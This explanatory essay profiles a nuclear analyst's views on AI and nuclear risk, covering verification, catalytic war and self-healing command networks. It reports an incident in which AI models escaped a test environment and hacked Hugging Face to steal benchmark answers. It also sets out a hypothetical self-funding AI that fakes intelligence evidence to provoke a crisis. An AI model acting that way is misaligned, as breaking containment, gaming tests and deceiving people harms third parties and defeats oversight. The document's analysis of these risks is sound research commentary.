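Panda turned his paper for the roundtable into a post for his Substack newsletter, Nukesletter, titled "Does the AI/Nuclear Weapons Analogy Really Make Sense?" He said it continued the AI theme of his previous post. He then discussed the subject for an hour on another podcast, Angry Planet, in an episode titled *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession*. Topics ranged from the Trump administration's habit of calling AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0" to whether AI needs its own version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

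Panda discussed AI repeatedly on his podcast in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On 25 August, in *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (2026), his guests were Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who had written that automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a launch knowing what would follow, but an automated system would launch without hesitating. Panda had addressed a similar problem in his book on North Korea when he discussed fail-deadly command.

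Two weeks later he interviewed Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the institute where Panda chairs the working group, in *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (2026). They discussed how AI could change command and control in all nine nuclear-armed states, and the mismatch between fast-moving technology and a cautious nuclear culture. On 9 October he spoke to Christopher David LaRoche, a fellow in his programme at Carnegie, in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026). LaRoche and Panda argued that governing AI at home was harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it.

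The podcast came out every two weeks, so three episodes on AI in just over six weeks made up most of its output for that period. His published writing focused much less on AI. In mid-September 2026, the five latest articles on his website were about North Korea, Iran's missile links with Pyongyang, a new uranium plant, American power and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only one of the five latest newsletter posts was about AI. So AI had become a major focus by then, as he said, but it had not replaced the subjects he was known for.

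### The summer of 2026

Panda has explained clearly what changed his mind about the usefulness of AI. The best evidence for his thinking on its dangers is his newsletter post of 4 September, in which he asks whether an AI system that pays for its own operation could set off a war between two nuclear-armed states. He wrote that he had spent quite a bit of time "marveling at this summer's artificial intelligence (AI) mishaps". He was referring to recent cases in which AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, had escaped containment during tests.

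The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure, according to Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, as Sherman reported in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the models had broken out of a test environment to steal a benchmark's answers.

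Platformer called the Hugging Face break-in the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. They broke in to get the answers to a test they were taking. That is probably the most worrying part for someone who studies how wars start by accident, because it means a system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that looks harmless.

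Panda's language was firmer in September than in February. In the roundtable paper, he wrote that AI "may" have catastrophic or existential consequences and suggested it might spread gradually, as electricity did, without a moment comparable to Hiroshima. In September, he wrote that existing systems had crossed important capability thresholds and that their immediate successors would "almost certainly" have transformative effects that were hard to predict.

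This was only a partial reversal. A technology can spread gradually and still be transformative, and in February Panda was writing an introduction for a mixed audience, which calls for caution. He also left aside whether the summer's incidents showed misalignment, meaning that the systems had aims their makers did not intend. The agents' capabilities had impressed him, as had the surprise their behaviour caused.

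### How he uses AI himself

Panda still uses AI himself, and in the December essay he calls his use "broad and deep". He contrasts this with the rest of his field, having come away from a meeting of nuclear policy leaders with the impression that most of them were not yet using AI in depth. He pays for models from OpenAI and Anthropic and uses them every day. He also runs four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on his own computer. He chose versions that rarely refuse a request, because the commercial products decline some of his more sensitive research questions.

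Panda uses AI partly to extend the open-source analysis he became known for. He has built programs that collect material from North Korean and Chinese state media. He also uses AI to simulate and draw missile trajectories. In another project, he analyses a large set of data from wargames, exercises in which people play out an imaginary conflict. Work like his Tokchon investigation still needs someone who knows what to look for, but AI can gather and sort the material far faster than a person.

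He also uses AI to fact-check his drafts, though he warns that models tend to be overconfident. He has it transcribe interviews, organise citations, plan travel and prepare briefings before he talks to journalists. His most ambitious experiment is a personal "agentic think tank", in which each agent has its own job description. An old laptop runs day and night to coordinate about 40 research agents.

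Panda says his AI tools give him more time each week to read, think and write. That is his own impression, and some of the time saved must go into building and maintaining the tools, though he enjoys that work. He says the cheapest subscriptions would be enough for most of what he does. He does not use AI for the content of his writing, including the newsletter, and he still does not enjoy reading most AI-written prose.

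## What does he argue about AI and nuclear weapons?

### The comparison with the bomb

People who fear that AI could be catastrophic often look to nuclear weapons for lessons. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for regulating AI internationally, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Academics often draw on the comparison too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on the nuclear domain.

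Panda thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful up to a point. In his paper for the February 2026 roundtable published by the Federation of American Scientists, he argues that deterrence was not alone in making nuclear weapons easier to manage, and credits other factors such as inspections, American alliances and arms control. He spends much of the paper explaining why governments would struggle to build equivalents for AI.

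The system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons works by counting material. Manhattan Project scientists already knew that the bomb had no essential secret, because the physics was becoming common knowledge. But a bomb needs fissile material, and Panda notes that only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable. The IAEA can also use physics to define a "significant quantity" of each, mostly in advance. Inspectors can then account for all the relevant material in a country and check that none is missing.

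Some proposals treat computing power, or compute, as the fissile material of AI, because advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips. Panda objects that nobody can define a significant quantity of compute. A developer's results with a given number of chips also depend on its data, training methods and model design, so two companies with identical data centres could build very different systems. And private companies, not states, make and distribute the chips.

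Improving training methods would complicate a treaty capping compute, which Andrea Miotti proposed in 2023 and Panda cites as an example. A model built under the cap could be more dangerous than one that would have broken it a few years earlier, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. But a cap could still help slow AI development without marking the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. Washington and Moscow set the warhead limit in New START in a similar way, by negotiating a number that both could accept. Panda's objection is much stronger against copying the IAEA's accounting than against a negotiated cap.

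Countries would also need a reason to sign. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise never to seek them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states agree to work towards disarmament. Panda calls an equivalent for AI a "tall task", because it would have to satisfy the countries leading in AI, those close behind and those with very little. AI Frontiers' article adds that AI is a general-purpose technology. This makes it harder to share the benefits while withholding the danger. A country can have nuclear power stations without having the bomb, but a model that writes one company's software may also be able to break into another's.

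Governments may not agree on when the danger has arrived. After the bombing of Hiroshima and the American statement that followed, the whole world knew that atomic weapons existed, but their spread was less obvious. When the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces, but analysts disagreed about the cause, and President Truman apparently remained sceptical long afterwards. Panda expects that a breakthrough in AI could also go unnoticed for a time. Or there may be no single breakthrough, and AI may spread through armies and economies over decades. He credits some of his ideas to Iskander Rehman, who asks in his Modern War Institute essay *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* how useful the comparison with nuclear weapons is for an AI that surpasses people in every field.

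AI's lack of a "Hiroshima moment" may matter less than it seems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima but only six years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so a bad scare might be enough to start negotiations over AI.

Panda argues that much of the danger in the Cuban missile crisis came from misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations, not from the bomb's existence alone. He therefore thinks that aligning AI systems with their makers' aims is only part of making them safe. An army could put a well-aligned system into service too early, skip tests because a rival seems to be ahead, or give it to unreliable operators. The United States vets people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program. Panda wants similar checks for people who run AI in sensitive military settings, partly because some users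 have changed their behaviour after long contact with chatbots.

Panda doesn't deny that alignment is necessary. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could object that he has the priorities wrong, because a careful organisation cannot control a system that outwits it. But this objection is weak for the AI that armies are likely to adopt first.

He and LaRoche took the criticism further in a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs. Their preference for governing AI at home first is practical, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without anyone else's consent. But Panda's roundtable paper cites arms-race motives as a reason for cutting corners. A government that fears falling behind may refuse to regulate its own companies until it can verify that its rivals are regulating theirs.

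### Lessons from nuclear verification

Panda finds the nuclear comparison helpful in some areas, including verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post from September 2026, he and James McKeon, a friend who has also worked on nuclear weapons, address people designing ways to check limits on AI. They complain that these people often switch between two quite different kinds of nuclear verification without distinguishing them.

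The IAEA checks that an individual country's nuclear programme is civilian, and people working on AI usually borrow this model for monitoring data centres. Arms control agreements, by contrast, are between rivals that already have the weapons, and each side wants to know whether the other is keeping to agreed limits. Their methods range from the very intrusive inspections of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty's monitoring system, which works entirely from a distance. An "IAEA for AI" may therefore be the wrong design for a deal between Washington and Beijing, since neither would be trying to prove that its AI is civilian.

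Panda and McKeon also argue that good verification can give a government grounds to stop preparing for the worst case, which is useful even if it never catches anyone cheating. A government that cannot see what a rival is doing tends to plan for the worst, and it finds the most damaging possibilities hardest to rule out. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. The equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligence will escape control or that an adversary will reach some critical threshold first.

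Much of their advice is about preparation. They urge specialists to settle definitions and procedures, which they call "really annoying (and critical)", and to do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. They also want technical advisers in place early. They think politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins in early 1963, when the main dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive test ban was how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted more because their instruments could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Soviets wanted fewer because they feared spying. That summer, the two countries settled for a treaty that left underground testing legal.

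Lin (2025) raises a tougher objection. He thinks states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections". Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but software has no fixed size or place, and a military could show them one version and install another after they leave. If Lin is right, better politics would not be enough to produce an agreement. He suggests that each country reduce the risks of its own systems, which requires no treaty.

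Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on either subject alone. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that rivals can reach such agreements. But that was a statement of principle, and neither country can check whether the other is observing it, so Lin's objection stands.

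Panda and McKeon end by proposing an "expert verification exchange". They think people in the two fields need to talk to each other more, and McKeon is working on a new project in this area. The Institute for Security and Technology already runs a related accelerator that teaches mid-career national security professionals about AI, and its first group spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Murphy describes in *Two Black Boxes*. Panda and McKeon are more concerned that people who understand AI know too little about how governments negotiate an agreement and make it last.

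### A war started by a self-sovereign AI

Panda's most speculative argument starts from catalytic nuclear war, an old problem in nuclear strategy. In such a war, a third party deliberately provokes two nuclear-armed rivals into fighting, or worsens an existing crisis between them, because it expects to gain. The third party might be a smaller nuclear power, an ally of one of the rivals, or a terrorist group. Sometimes it wants only a crisis, for example to draw a powerful patron into its own dispute.

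In his September 2026 post, Panda asks what happens if C is a self-sovereign AI, a hypothetical system that pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement. It might earn money through routine online work or steal it from poorly protected banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Because it could rent computing power in many places, switching off one company's data centre would not stop it.

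Panda argues that an AI might cause a war or a crisis while pursuing a mundane goal, such as more computing power or an advantage over another AI. A human third party, by contrast, would have to want the war, or at least the crisis. The AI also would not need access to nuclear weapons or any other nuclear system, which separates Panda's concern from the better-known fear that a military will put a bad AI in charge of its missiles.

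In one of his scenarios, the AI poses online as a human open-source analyst who specialises in B's missiles. It earns a good reputation, and A's intelligence agencies begin to follow it. During a crisis, it publishes false but consistent evidence that B has moved warheads to a forward base. A's analysts believe it because the source has never been wrong before. They conclude that they would have less warning of an attack, and A puts its forces on higher alert.

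Panda concedes that the scenario assumes A is not using equally capable AI, which might expose the fake. It also assumes that A's analysts would give great weight to a public account that they could check against satellites and intercepted communications. The danger would be greatest if they ran out of time to check. AI might make the error more likely. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in 2025 that software that merges many sources into one picture can create "false confidence" in the result, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

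The assumptions about alignment are more questionable. Panda accepts that reasonably well-aligned agents should not set out to cause a nuclear war, and sees the danger in how they might pursue ordinary goals. But an agent that fabricates evidence in a crisis or pays a militia to attack a border is already badly misaligned, whatever its final goal, unless a human has told it to do these things. The scenarios therefore require an AI that can support itself and either a failure of alignment or a malicious owner.

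The Hugging Face break-in makes such a failure easier to imagine, but it is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. OpenAI's models were not earning the money to run themselves, and stealing a test's answers is far simpler than maintaining a false identity for years. Panda's title calls the problem "plausible" and "near-term", and the summer's events are better evidence that it is plausible than that it is near-term.

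His point about attribution holds up better. Even if A discovers that an AI is behind an attack, it may not be able to prove who controls the AI, and frightened leaders may assume that B does. In principle, knowing that such systems exist could make leaders more cautious, because B might be innocent. But B could also blame such a system for its own attacks, and A would know this.

A direct line between governments might help. Al-Sayed (2026) reported in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that Trump and Xi might discuss a channel for AI incidents at their November summit in Shenzhen. The usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987 and which operates around the clock. Such a channel lets B deny responsibility quickly, but it gives A no reason to believe the denial.

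A week after Panda's post, Shanahan mentioned it in a speech to the Arms Control Association, *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026). The association's magazine, Arms Control Today, published a version of the speech in November 2026. Shanahan argued that the gravest risks may have little to do with giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. AI could instead change what commanders believe, speed up their decisions and increasingly act in the world on people's behalf. His argument supports Panda's claim that the danger may begin well outside nuclear systems, but it does not depend on an AI that runs itself.

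Several writers think that such exotic cases distract from more likely ones. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems can already raise the risk by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the fear that AI will launch the weapons. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, accuses the technology world of imagining doomsdays while ignoring a real scare between nuclear powers.

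They make the better case about priorities, since the risks they describe require no new kind of AI. But Panda's scenarios also depend on people being misled in a crisis, so giving leaders more time and better ways to check information would help against both sets of risks.

### Self-healing command networks

*‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents* (Panda, November 2026) describes a command network that governments might choose to build, which AI agents would repair during a crisis or even a nuclear war. The agents would assess the damage, find another way to connect leaders with their forces, and make the change themselves. One "overseer" agent might direct thousands of others. Nobody has built such a system. Panda developed the idea in a memo for a workshop in Washington.

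Strategists have long assumed that once a nuclear war begins, command networks only get worse. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces have reasons to adopt dangerous policies. They may plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive, or turn to pre-delegation, one of the options Panda had weighed for Kim. A leader who trusted the network to repair itself could risk waiting. The network might also still work well enough for the two sides to negotiate an end to the war.

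But Panda points out that the fear of losing control also restrains leaders. Even a leader who sees some advantage in using one or two nuclear weapons has to consider that nobody may be able to stop what follows. If the network could survive the first exchange, limited nuclear use might seem less risky, so a self-healing network that worked as intended could make war more likely.

The network could also fail. The agents would give an enemy another layer to attack, and operators could not verify what that layer was doing. An officer who received an order by a route that did not exist an hour earlier would have to trust that the agents had built the route correctly and that no enemy controlled them. People would have little time to check thousands of changes during a war, and if they insisted on approving each one, the network would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

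The memo presents both cases and says it is not obvious which is stronger in theory. Panda nonetheless calls the system a "bad idea" in practice and hopes that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons are too conservative to rush into it. His main near-term worry is that a rival will field agents it has not tested. He recommends that Washington discourage this, help establish a norm against interfering with other countries' NC3, and study where agents would be least risky.

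The norm would be difficult to establish. A military planning to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch has good reason to attack the enemy's communications too, and few governments would give up that option for a promise they cannot verify. The United States also does not seem to be rushing to automate. In a June 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work had not stopped.

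Other measures could address the fear behind the idea. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make it less urgent to keep every link working in the first minutes of a war. It also recommends that militaries report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and accept independent audits.

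The network Panda imagines would keep a leader in control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines the opposite use of automation, in which a leader gives up control to make a nuclear threat more believable.

They tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the launch. However, they knew the launch was automatic because they had read it in the scenario. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had given up the power to change its mind, which is the hardest part of the problem because those enemies could not inspect the software to check.

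Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them. They cite as a precedent the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, which was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer. Moscow built it to guarantee retaliation because it feared losing contact, and the same fear might tempt a government to build a self-healing network. Panda's proposed norm against interfering with command networks would have the awkward effect of also protecting an automated launch system from sabotage.
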